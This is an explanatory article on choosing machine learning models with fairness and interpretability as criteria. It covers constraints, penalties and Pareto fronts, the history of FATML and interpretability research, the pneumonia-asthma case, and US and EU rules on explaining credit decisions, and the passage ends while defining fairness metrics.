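# Fairness and interpretability as conditions for choosing a machine learning model

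## How models are chosen, and how fairness and interpretability became criteria

Machine learning is the practice of building a predictive program, called a model, by fitting it to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Lenders use models to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals to predict who will fall ill, and courts to predict who will offend again. Developers usually fit more than one model, because they can fit many to the same records by varying the type, inputs and settings. Deciding which one to use is called model selection.

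Developers have usually chosen a model by comparing how accurately the candidates predict. In the 2010s, researchers in two programmes argued that accuracy is not enough when a model is used to make decisions about people. Those in Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FATML) focused mainly on models that disadvantage people by race, sex or similar traits, while those in interpretable machine learning focused on models that nobody can understand. Their work added fairness and interpretability as criteria for the best model, and the two can favour different candidates.

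### Choosing by validation error

A lender might have records of 50,000 past loans. Each record holds what the lender knew when the borrower applied, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job. Practitioners call these inputs features. The record also holds the outcome to predict, which is whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

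Before training, the developer chooses which features to include, which type of model to fit, and the values of a few settings called hyperparameters, such as how many decision trees the model may contain and how deep each may grow. Each combination yields another candidate model, and a search over a few settings easily produces several hundred.

A model that closely matches past records may still predict badly for new applicants. This can happen through overfitting, in which a flexible model picks up coincidences, such as the fact that the borrowers who applied in one particular week all repaid. To guard against it, developers split the records into three sets. They fit every candidate model on the training set, compare the candidates on a validation set that wasn't used in training, and ordinarily choose the one with the lowest validation error. With several hundred candidates, the best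 score is probably partly due to luck, so developers measure the chosen model one last time on a test set that wasn't used for training or selection. When records are scarce, developers often prefer cross-validation to a single split. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and validate on the fifth, repeat until each part has been used once for validation, and average the results.

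The rule does not define "error". The simplest measure is accuracy, which *FAIRPLAI* (2025), a paper on fair and private machine learning, defines as the number of correct predictions divided by the total. Error is one minus accuracy. Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. If 90% of borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everybody has an accuracy of 0.90 but identifies none of the borrowers who default. In medicine, developers often prioritize recall, the share of true cases that the model detects, because a missed diagnosis can do serious harm.

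Another common measure, much used in lending, is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who repaid as safer than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC needs no cut-off between approval and refusal. People who choose a measure are already judging which mistakes matter, even before anyone raises fairness.

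No single type of model performs best on every data set by these measures. *TabArena* (2025) is a continuously maintained benchmark for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns like the lender's. Gradient-boosted trees still performed strongly on it. These models add up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Deep neural networks had caught up when they had more computing time and several were combined. Foundation models, which are already trained and need no further fitting to the new table, did best on smaller data sets. The benchmark also includes models that a person can read, such as logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) compares both with other models on the benchmark's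 51 data sets. But the leaderboard ranks all of them by how well they predict, so a lender who followed it would be applying the ordinary rule.

### Constraints, penalties and the Pareto front

Suppose the lender has narrowed its search to five models. The figures are imaginary, but the types of model are common. A and B are boosted trees with different settings. Each contains hundreds of trees, so they are black boxes, meaning that no person can follow the calculation from an applicant's details to the prediction. C and D are additive models, which give every feature its own curve and sum the results, so a reader can look up what an income of $40,000 contributes. E is a short scorecard of perhaps eight questions, with points for each answer. C, D and E are interpretable, or readable, because a person can follow the model's own structure from inputs to prediction.

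| Model | Type | Accuracy | Approval-rate ratio | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Boosted trees | 0.860 | 0.71 | No |
| B | Boosted trees | 0.855 | 0.83 | No |
| C | Additive model | 0.853 | 0.78 | Yes |
| D | Additive model | 0.848 | 0.84 | Yes |
| E | Short scorecard | 0.830 | 0.81 | Yes |

The approval-rate ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group. If 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and model A approves 600 from the favoured group and 426 from the other, the ratio is 426/600, or 0.71. If model B approves 600 and 498, the ratio is 0.83. This ratio is one of many measures of fairness, which later sections define and compare.

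If the lender considers only accuracy, it chooses A. Now suppose it requires a ratio of at least 0.80. This is a constraint, a condition a model must meet to be considered, however accurate it is. It rules out A and C, and the lender chooses B, the most accurate of the rest. If the lender instead requires only that a person can read the model, that rules out A and B, and it chooses C. Applying both constraints leaves D and E, and the lender chooses D. It therefore chooses a different model under each of the four rules. Meeting both constraints lowers accuracy by 0.012 compared with A, or 12 more wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants.

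A penalty works differently. It is a deduction from a model's score for falling short on a criterion, and enough accuracy can outweigh it. Let the lender deduct 0.03 times the shortfall below 0.80:

score = accuracy − 0.03 × max(0, 0.80 − ratio)

Model A falls short by 0.09, so it loses 0.0027 and scores 0.8573. Model B has no shortfall and keeps its 0.855. The lender still takes A, the model with the lowest ratio of the five. For B to overtake A, the weight would have to exceed 0.005/0.09, about 0.056. If the lender considers only the readable models, the weight would have to exceed 0.25 for D to overtake C, because C misses the floor by just 0.02 and its penalty is small. A penalty therefore doesn't guarantee any particular level of fairness, but it sets an explicit rate for trading accuracy against fairness. It also avoids the sharp cutoff of a constraint, which rejects a model with a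 ratio of 0.799 and accepts one with 0.800. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) suggests an asymmetric loss, which treats deviations above and below the required level differently. A model fairer than required is acceptable, though the developer should still count the accuracy lost in getting there.

A lender who has not settled on a floor or weights can still discard the candidates that make no sense under either. A candidate is on the Pareto front if no other candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. On accuracy and ratio alone, the front is A, B and D, because B beats C on both criteria, and B and D both beat E. If readability is added as a yes-or-no criterion, C joins the front, because the only readable models with a better ratio are less accurate. E, the eight-question scorecard, stays off because D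 is also readable and does better on the other two criteria. If the lender graded readability by length, however, E would probably join the front too. The front therefore depends on how finely the lender measures each criterion, and the lender still has to judge which of the candidates on it to choose.

In real searches too, a developer who varies the strength of a fairness penalty gets a range of candidates, from the most accurate to the fairest, with no single best one, as *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (2025) describes. But according to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), models of similar accuracy can differ vastly in their effect on disadvantaged groups, as A and B do in the table. Where that holds, a company that searches for a much fairer model may find one with little loss of accuracy.

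The table shows each figure as exact, but in practice the figures are uncertain. If A and B disagree about 5% of applicants and the validation set has 1,000 of them, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about 0.007, which is larger than the 0.005 that separates them. Approval rates in small groups are noisier still. A candidate that meets the floor on one split of the data may therefore miss it on another. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* addresses this by resampling the data many times, fitting a model at the required level of fairness each time, and measuring its fairness and accuracy on the validation records. The choice is then based on both measures together across all the repetitions.

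### From a workshop in Montreal to a conference

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first FATML workshop on 12 December 2014, at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) in Montreal. Their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, took up a White House report on big data from earlier that year, which had warned that data-driven decisions could discriminate unintentionally and that people could not see how such decisions were made. The organisers proposed to treat these issues both as "challenging constraints on the practical application of machine learning" and as problems open to new computational solutions. Their questions to the field covered both fairness and interpretability from the start, including how to keep classification accuracy high while eliminating discriminatory bias, and how to design classifiers that are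 expressive yet easy to interpret.

The programme was broader than model selection. Mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a participant's account, describes Sorelle Friedler presenting work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian on a recurring difficulty in this field. Removing race from a model that sorts job applications does not remove the effect of race, because other features, such as postal code, carry much of the same information. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed cryptographic proofs that an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone. As mathbabe points out, such proofs would establish consistent treatment but would not make an unfair algorithm fair. Foster Provost described a method for explaining a black-box model's prediction about a Facebook user by listing the "likes" that contributed most to it. The closing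 panel argued over whether credit-scoring models should be open to public inspection.

The workshops continued yearly. In February 2018 the community held its own peer-reviewed conference, FAT*, at New York University's law school. The conference, called ACM FAccT since 2020, announced 17 papers and more than 450 expected attendees. One of the two best-paper awards went to Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson for an analysis of how much accuracy a classifier must give up to meet a fairness requirement. The fifth workshop met in Stockholm that July. In its call for papers, FAT/ML (2018) asked how formal fairness criteria trade off against each other, and who should decide what is fair once fairness becomes an objective for an algorithm. After a meeting of some fifty experts, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) reported in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that fairness and transparency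 had grown within about two years from a niche topic to a major subfield. They also thought that understanding of the field's basic questions, starting with what fairness should mean, was still in its infancy.

### What the FATML principles ask of a developer

The programme's most direct advice on choosing a model came out of *Data, Responsibly* (2016), a week-long seminar held that July at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. A working group there drafted seven principles for accountable algorithms, which the Dagstuhl report lists as auditability, error and uncertainty, explainability, fairness, human experimentation, privacy and responsibility. In November, Diakopoulos and Friedler (2016) presented a shortened list of five to a wider public in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable*. The version FATML adopted, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement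 for Algorithms*, keeps responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Its thirteen signatories left out privacy and human experimentation because, they said, other guidance covers them well.

They describe the five principles as equally important, so accuracy is still a criterion but no longer takes priority over the others. They also propose that developers write a public statement of the system's social impact and revisit it at the design stage, before launch and after launch. The statement comes with a list of first steps, three of which directly concern model selection.

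For explainability, machine learning developers should consider whether they can use a directly interpretable or explainable model. For fairness, those building an automated decision tool should deploy a "fairness-aware" algorithm, which accounts for disparities between groups when it learns from the data. They should also calculate the rate of each type of error for each group. A lender, for example, might refuse someone who would have repaid or approve someone who defaults, and these errors affect different people.

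The comparison of errors would add information missing from the five-model table, because an approval-rate ratio does not measure whether approvals were correct. Two groups can have equal approval rates even when the lender turns away far more creditworthy applicants from one than from the other.

The principles are weak as rules for selection, though, because they set no minimum for any measure and don't specify how much accuracy a developer should give up. The signatories say they deliberately left some terms under-specified so that the principles would apply broadly. A lender who considered the additive models, wrote down reasons for rejecting them and launched model B could claim to have followed the advice on interpretability. FATML asked developers to consider fairness and interpretability when choosing a model, but left it to them, or to the law, to make either one a constraint.

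### The interpretability programme

Research on readable models is much older than the 2010s, but it gained its own regular meetings in that decade. The first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning took place in New York on 23 June 2016, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) lists Rich Caruana and Hanna Wallach among the speakers. Wallach had also spoken at the first FATML workshop. The second interpretability workshop was held in Sydney in August 2017, and the series had reached its fifth workshop by July 2020.

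In ICML's 2017 *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, the organisers argued for interpretability by pointing to people who use predictions, such as doctors choosing treatments, judges deciding prison sentences and executives deciding whether to enter a market. They wrote that deep neural networks and large ensembles often predict better than anything else, but that a black box "offers little comfort to decision makers". They wanted methods that produce interpretable models with excellent accuracy, so that professionals would adopt them and use them safely. Their list of topics included rule learning and additive models, which suit developers looking for a readable model. It also included ways of interpreting black boxes after training. A developer using this approach keeps the black box and adds a post hoc explanation, which is an account of its prediction produced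 by a separate method.

A larger symposium, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, followed at NIPS in Long Beach on 7 December 2017, organised by Andrew Gordon Wilson, Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard, Caruana and William Herlands. Its abstract gives two further reasons to understand a model. One is scientific, since someone who can read the structure of a model that predicts crime may learn what drives crime and design better policy. The other is safety, since the engineers of a self-driving car need to understand its rare but serious mistakes. The day included a staged debate over whether interpretability is necessary at all, and the launch of a challenge to build explainable models.

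### Shared ground and different aims

Researchers in both programmes objected to the ordinary rule. Fairness research moves attention "away from a single metric of performance", in the words of *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), and so does interpretability research. Both programmes were also concerned with the same kinds of decisions, especially in courts and medicine, and some work belonged to both. One paper on interpretable learning, by Richard Phillips, Kyu Hyun Chang and Friedler, appears in both *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017) and the proceedings of the first FAT* conference, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018). The papers of the Long Beach symposium, collected in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), include one on training a transparent model to imitate a black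 box, a method that the paper's earlier title presented as a way of detecting bias.

Even so, the two literatures stayed fairly separate. A citation analysis summarised in *Explaining Explanations* (2018) covered 289 core papers and 12,412 papers citing them, and found interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness in different research communities. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the papers published from 2018 to 2021 by FAccT, the successor to FATML, and found that 69% dealt with fairness and 26% with transparency, with some counted under both. Papers on explainability formed a cluster about as large as the one on fairness in machine learning, but with weaker citation links to the other clusters. Most of the fairness papers concerned differences in outcomes between social groups, and relatively few concerned whether the procedure itself was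 fair, which is where being able to read the model would seem to matter most.

The two criteria are kept separate because they require different evidence. An auditor can compute an approval-rate ratio from the model's decisions and the applicants' groups alone, but has to look inside the model to judge its readability. A model can also meet one criterion and fail the other. Model C in the table is readable but misses the floor of 0.80, while B clears the floor but is not readable. Readability shows exactly how a model handles its features, but that is not enough to certify fairness, according to *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023), because harmless-looking features can carry information about a sensitive one through complicated relationships. For example, a reader of scorecard E might see that it awards ten points for five years at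 the same address. Whether that lowers one group's approval rate depends on how often members of each group move house, and the scorecard does not contain that information.

The programmes also differed in who the explanations were meant for. The interpretability workshops focused mainly on professionals who must act on a prediction, and the symposium added scientists and engineers. Under the FATML principles, explanations must be in non-technical terms for "end-users and other stakeholders", and developers should plan how they will explain decisions to the people subject to them. A loan officer with time to study the curves of additive model D might be satisfied with it, but the curves might mean nothing to a rejected applicant.

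## Why predictions must be explained, and to whom

A lender that uses a model to decide on loans may have to explain it to several people, and the model must meet different requirements for each. A rejected applicant wants to know why the lender refused her. The loan officer wants to know whether to trust the prediction in this case, and the regulator wants to know whether the lender treats applicants lawfully.

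### Goals that a score leaves out

Many models need no explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give postal code sorting, ad servers and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They argue that an explanation is unnecessary if bad results have no significant consequences, or if long study and real use have given people good reason to trust the system.

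In their view, explanation becomes necessary when the problem is incompletely formalised, meaning that the developers cannot write down everything they want from the model as a score. A lender can score repayment and set a floor of 0.80 for the approval-rate ratio, but "do not discriminate" also covers biases that nobody has thought to measure. Another case is a mismatched objective. For example, a clinical model may be optimised for controlling cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment.

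Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. A lender unsure whether model A is more accurate than model B can measure that uncertainty and reduce it by collecting more records, but more records do not help with a goal that is missing from the score. An explanation can help by showing someone who knows the goal how the model reaches its predictions.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had similarly argued that people ask for interpretability when a model's performance on test data does not capture the consequences of using it in the real world. The argument also implies that the more of its goals a lender can turn into constraints and penalties, the less it has to rely on someone interpreting the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that researchers on fairness and privacy had formalised some of their criteria and made progress without interpretability.

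They also distinguish global explanations, which describe the patterns in a whole model, from local ones, which give the reasons for a single decision. They expect that people looking for bias will need a global explanation, while people who want one decision justified will need a local one.

### The person decided about

A rejected applicant can use an explanation to correct a mistake or to get approved next time. Suppose a lender uses scorecard E and approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant scores 44, with only 4 of the 12 points for debt because her debts exceed 40% of her income. With smaller debts she would have received all 12 and passed with 52. If the lender has counted a loan that she already repaid, she can prove the error. If the figure is right, she knows how much to pay off. She also received none of the 10 points for time at her current address, because she moved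 last year. This also lowered her score, but she can only wait for it to change.

According to Lipton, people can contest a decision only if its explanation presents clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and if they have a way to dispute those claims and get the decision changed if the claims are false. "Your profile does not meet our criteria" fails the first condition because it gives the applicant nothing to check. Lipton found in 2016 that interpretability researchers had written little about contesting decisions.

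Lenders have reason to be wary of telling applicants how to improve their scores. Lipton points out that borrowers can lower their measured debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same amount, which does not make them more likely to repay. If many borrowers do this, the model's predictions get worse. A lender that plans to explain its decisions therefore has reason to prefer features that applicants can improve only by becoming safer borrowers.

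The applicant needs a local explanation that accurately describes the calculation the lender used. Scorecard E provides one directly. For model B's boosted trees, the lender would have to add a post hoc explanation. A later section examines whether such explanations are faithful.

### The professional who relies on the model

Doctors and loan officers need to catch a faulty prediction before they act on it. The standard example is a set of models for pneumonia.

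In the 1990s a US project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, applied eight methods to the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. They trained the models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died, and the eight models' error rates differed by less than one percentage point.

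One of the methods, which produced readable rules, learned from one of the project's data sets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than others. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and reached care faster, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they might have sent home patients who survived only because of intensive care.

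The test data could not reveal this fault because the prediction was correct for the test patients, who had all been in hospital. Those with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die under usual hospital care but 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 25% would look badly wrong on the test records, so a developer who chose by validation error would choose the dangerous model that predicts 5%. More records from the same hospitals would only make the estimate of 5% more precise.

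In symbols, the models estimated

P(death | patient's features, usual hospital care)

while the doctors needed

P(death | patient's features, sent home).

The records held no outcomes of the second kind. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, therefore describe the case as a model applied to the wrong question. The original team had stated its assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but this assumption failed for patients with asthma. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) attributes the problem to the labels instead. The training and test labels both recorded deaths under unequal care, but the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk under equal care. On either account, the test data had the same flaw as the training data.

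The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, though on another the gap was only about 0.02. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The regression model had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. Caruana and colleagues say the team could also have repaired the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients. The team rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team in effect made readability a constraint and accepted a lower AUC to meet it.

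In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 56 terms to data from the 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. The model again showed the asthma pattern. It also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two patterns that had been missed in the earlier project. The researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert could delete such a term or redraw its curve.

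Lasko and colleagues agree that the readable model was valuable because it exposed the problem, but they object to changing the asthma weight by hand, because the model still predicts deaths in hospital for everybody else. Experts are also likely to notice only the patterns that contradict what they know. The 2015 model showed a small jump in risk at age 67, which its developers tentatively attributed to retirement and its effects on activity and health insurance. That may be right, but experts would also accept a false pattern that had an equally plausible explanation.

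The same paper also describes a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, too many to examine one by one. It instead lists the terms that add most to each patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning within 30 days, the list began with 40 inpatient visits, 19 of them in the past year. Such a list helps a doctor understand the patient's condition, but it would omit a term that wrongly lowers the risk, as asthma did. Somebody has to check the whole model before doctors rely on explanations of single cases.

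### Testing instead of explanation

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, argued the opposing case in a staged debate at the 2017 symposium in Long Beach (NeurIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). He said that testing is what matters in the end. Drug companies test a new drug in stages, beginning with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana answered with the pneumonia case, arguing that people can find some faults in a test only if they can understand the model. LeCun conceded that testers have to be careful.

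The comparison with drugs supports stricter testing than the pneumonia models had gone through. Drug trials assign treatment at random, so the equivalent would be to let the model decide who goes home for a random half of patients, and then compare deaths between the two halves. This would answer the doctors' question, and Cooper and colleagues wrote that such predictions needed careful validation, preferably in randomised trials. But the trial would have exposed the asthma fault through the deaths of asthmatic patients. It could also miss harm to a small group. If 1% of 2,000 patients were pregnant, each half would include about ten of them, too few to detect even a doubled risk. A doctor who has read the model knows which groups to watch, or can remove the fault before the trial begins.

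Lenders' records have a similar gap, because lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. They could find out by approving some of these applicants at random and bearing the losses. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest where mistakes do little harm and results arrive quickly, as with an ad server. It also concerns only whether the model works. Knowing that the lender tested its model well doesn't help a rejected applicant correct her debt record.

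Lipton raised a different objection, that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* separates several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning. Scorecard E is simulatable. The additive models C and D are decomposable, but few people would want to calculate their predictions by hand. A linear model with thousands of features may not be simulatable, and if engineers have heavily processed those features, it may not be decomposable either.

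Even a simple weight can mislead. For example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton also warned that doctors' wish for a model they understand could conflict with the aim of improving health care if developers give up predictive power merely to overcome resistance to new methods.

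At the same symposium as the debate, Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, criticized both sides. Researchers justified their methods by what doctors would accept, but few had asked doctors what they wanted. Opponents said it is unfair to demand explanations from machines because humans cannot explain their own decisions either. Lipton replied that almost everyone who says this still asks other people for their reasons.

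Doshi-Velez and Kim agreed that "interpretability" lacked a settled definition and proposed ways to test claims about it. The best evidence comes from experts doing the real task, such as doctors who find more errors when given the explanation. A cheaper experiment asks lay people to predict the model's output from its explanation. Researchers can also use a proxy that involves no people, such as the number of features, but only after human experiments have supported it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) later made the same complaint and focused on how researchers should conduct such studies.

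These replies accept most of Lipton's criticism. The claim "model D is interpretable" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "a loan officer can find a wrong entry with model D in five minutes." The pneumonia case meets this standard because specific people found and removed a specific fault.

### Regulators and the public

A lender, court or public agency that makes decisions about people has power over them, and explaining those decisions can help justify how it uses that power. Regulators and the public need to know what rule the organisation applies, whether it applies the rule to everybody, and whether the rule is lawful. A model's accuracy does not answer these questions. Lipton notes that a high AUC gives little assurance that a model predicting reoffending does not discriminate by race. People may also trust a crime forecast to be accurate but not to correct for racial bias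 in the police records behind it.

Even taken together, local explanations don't provide this kind of account. A lender might truthfully tell every rejected applicant that she had moved too recently, but none of them could see that the reason mostly affected one group. A regulator needs the whole model, the approval and error rates for each group, and the lender's reasons for rejecting other candidate models. Regulators have the staff and time to study a longer, more technical explanation than an applicant could use. They can also examine trade secrets the company would not publish.

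EU law has begun to give authorities such access. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to let bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation about AI systems through the market regulators. It also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies to provide access to some systems and explain them. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms. The public has no comparable right to inspect a lender's model and depends largely on what regulators and courts publish.

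### Notices of refusal in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant why. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The lender can't just cite internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

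The official commentary on the regulation explains how to draw reasons from a credit score. The lender must name factors that it actually scored and may not leave out a principal one, but more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. One acceptable method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the passing mark. If those people average 9 points for debt and 3 for time at an address, an applicant with 4 and 0 is five points below them on debt and three below on address, so debt comes first. The lender may instead compare her with all applicants, which could change the order, so two honest lenders with the same scorecard can give her different main reasons.

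The lender does not have to tell the applicant how or why a factor counted against her. A notice that mentions excessive debt lets her check the record, but the lender need not tell her that the limit was 40% of income. The duty therefore helps applicants contest errors more than it helps them get approved next time.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to machine learning in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It held that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them easily. In a later circular, the bureau warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if that reason did not reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. Forvis Mazars'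 *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the later circular among the withdrawn documents.

The bureau gave general grounds for the withdrawal. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau would reinstate even lawful guidance only if it was needed to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, and neither contains an exception for complex models. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) says that federal and state enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits will continue to shape what is expected of lenders. The 2026 change to US disparate impact rules, covered in a later section, concerns discrimination and not these notices. A US lender may therefore still choose a black box, but only if it can name the true principal reasons for each refusal.

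### Two European rulings on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Where such decisions are allowed, people generally have the right to contest them and may ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In credit, one company often calculates the score and another makes the decision, so it was unclear which of them owed the explanation.

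After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client relies heavily on it. Otherwise neither company might have had to explain anything, because the lender may not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

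On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice addressed what an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and a court later found that it had not done so adequately. The City of Vienna refused the customer's request to enforce that finding, and her appeal reached the Court of Justice.

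The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually used to turn her data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. For the applicant with scorecard E, that would mean telling her that debts below 40% of her income would have raised her score from 44 to 52, which is more than a US notice has to contain.

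If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law cannot simply exclude the customer's right in such cases. But the ruling does not require a readable model. A black box could pass if the lender can accurately describe how it used the person's data. A lender with a readable model could still fail to explain it, even after publishing the entire calculation.

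### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that the right also covers decisions a human makes based on the output. A bank could not avoid it by having a loan officer approve each refusal. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

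The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, did not change its date. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment does not mention it. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, dates that the amendment does not specifically address stay the same.

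Article 86 probably binds few lenders in practice yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk has been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every credit model that private lenders use today. It would also let a lender that keeps its old model after December 2027 avoid the new duty, while a competitor that replaces its model would have to comply. For now, a refused borrower in the EU has a firmer claim under the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

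## Turning fairness into a measurable condition

A lender that wants to make fairness a constraint must replace "do not discriminate" with a number it can compute for every candidate model. The approval-rate ratio in the five-model table is one such number. It covers all applicants, while other measures cover only those who would repay or only those the lender approves. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, and in most real populations no model can satisfy all of them.

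### Measures that compare groups

The simplest condition is equal approval rates, also known as demographic parity or statistical parity:

P(approved | group 1) = P(approved | group 2)

If an applicant's chance of approval does not depend on her group, the ratio of the groups' approval rates is 1. Requiring a ratio of at least 0.80 allows some difference between the rates.

Equal approval rates take no account of who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a condition called equalized odds, which compares applicants who would behave in the same way:

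P(approved | would repay, group 1) = P(approved | would repay, group 2)

P(approved | would default, group 1) = P(approved | would default, group 2)

The first line compares true positive rates (TPR), the share of creditworthy applicants the lender approves. The second compares false positive rates (FPR), the share of future defaulters the lender approves. Hardt and colleagues use the term "equal opportunity" for the first line alone.

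Predictive parity reverses the order and asks how approved applicants turn out:

P(would repay | approved, group 1) = P(would repay | approved, group 2)

This probability is the model's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV). Calibration applies the same idea to every score. Among applicants whom the model gives a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% in each group should repay. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If the lender approves everyone above 60%, and most approved applicants score around 90% in group 1 but 65% in group 2, a larger share of those approved in group 2 will default.

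Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares people instead of groups. Similar applicants x and x′ must have similar chances:

|P(x approved) − P(x′ approved)| ≤ d(x, x′)

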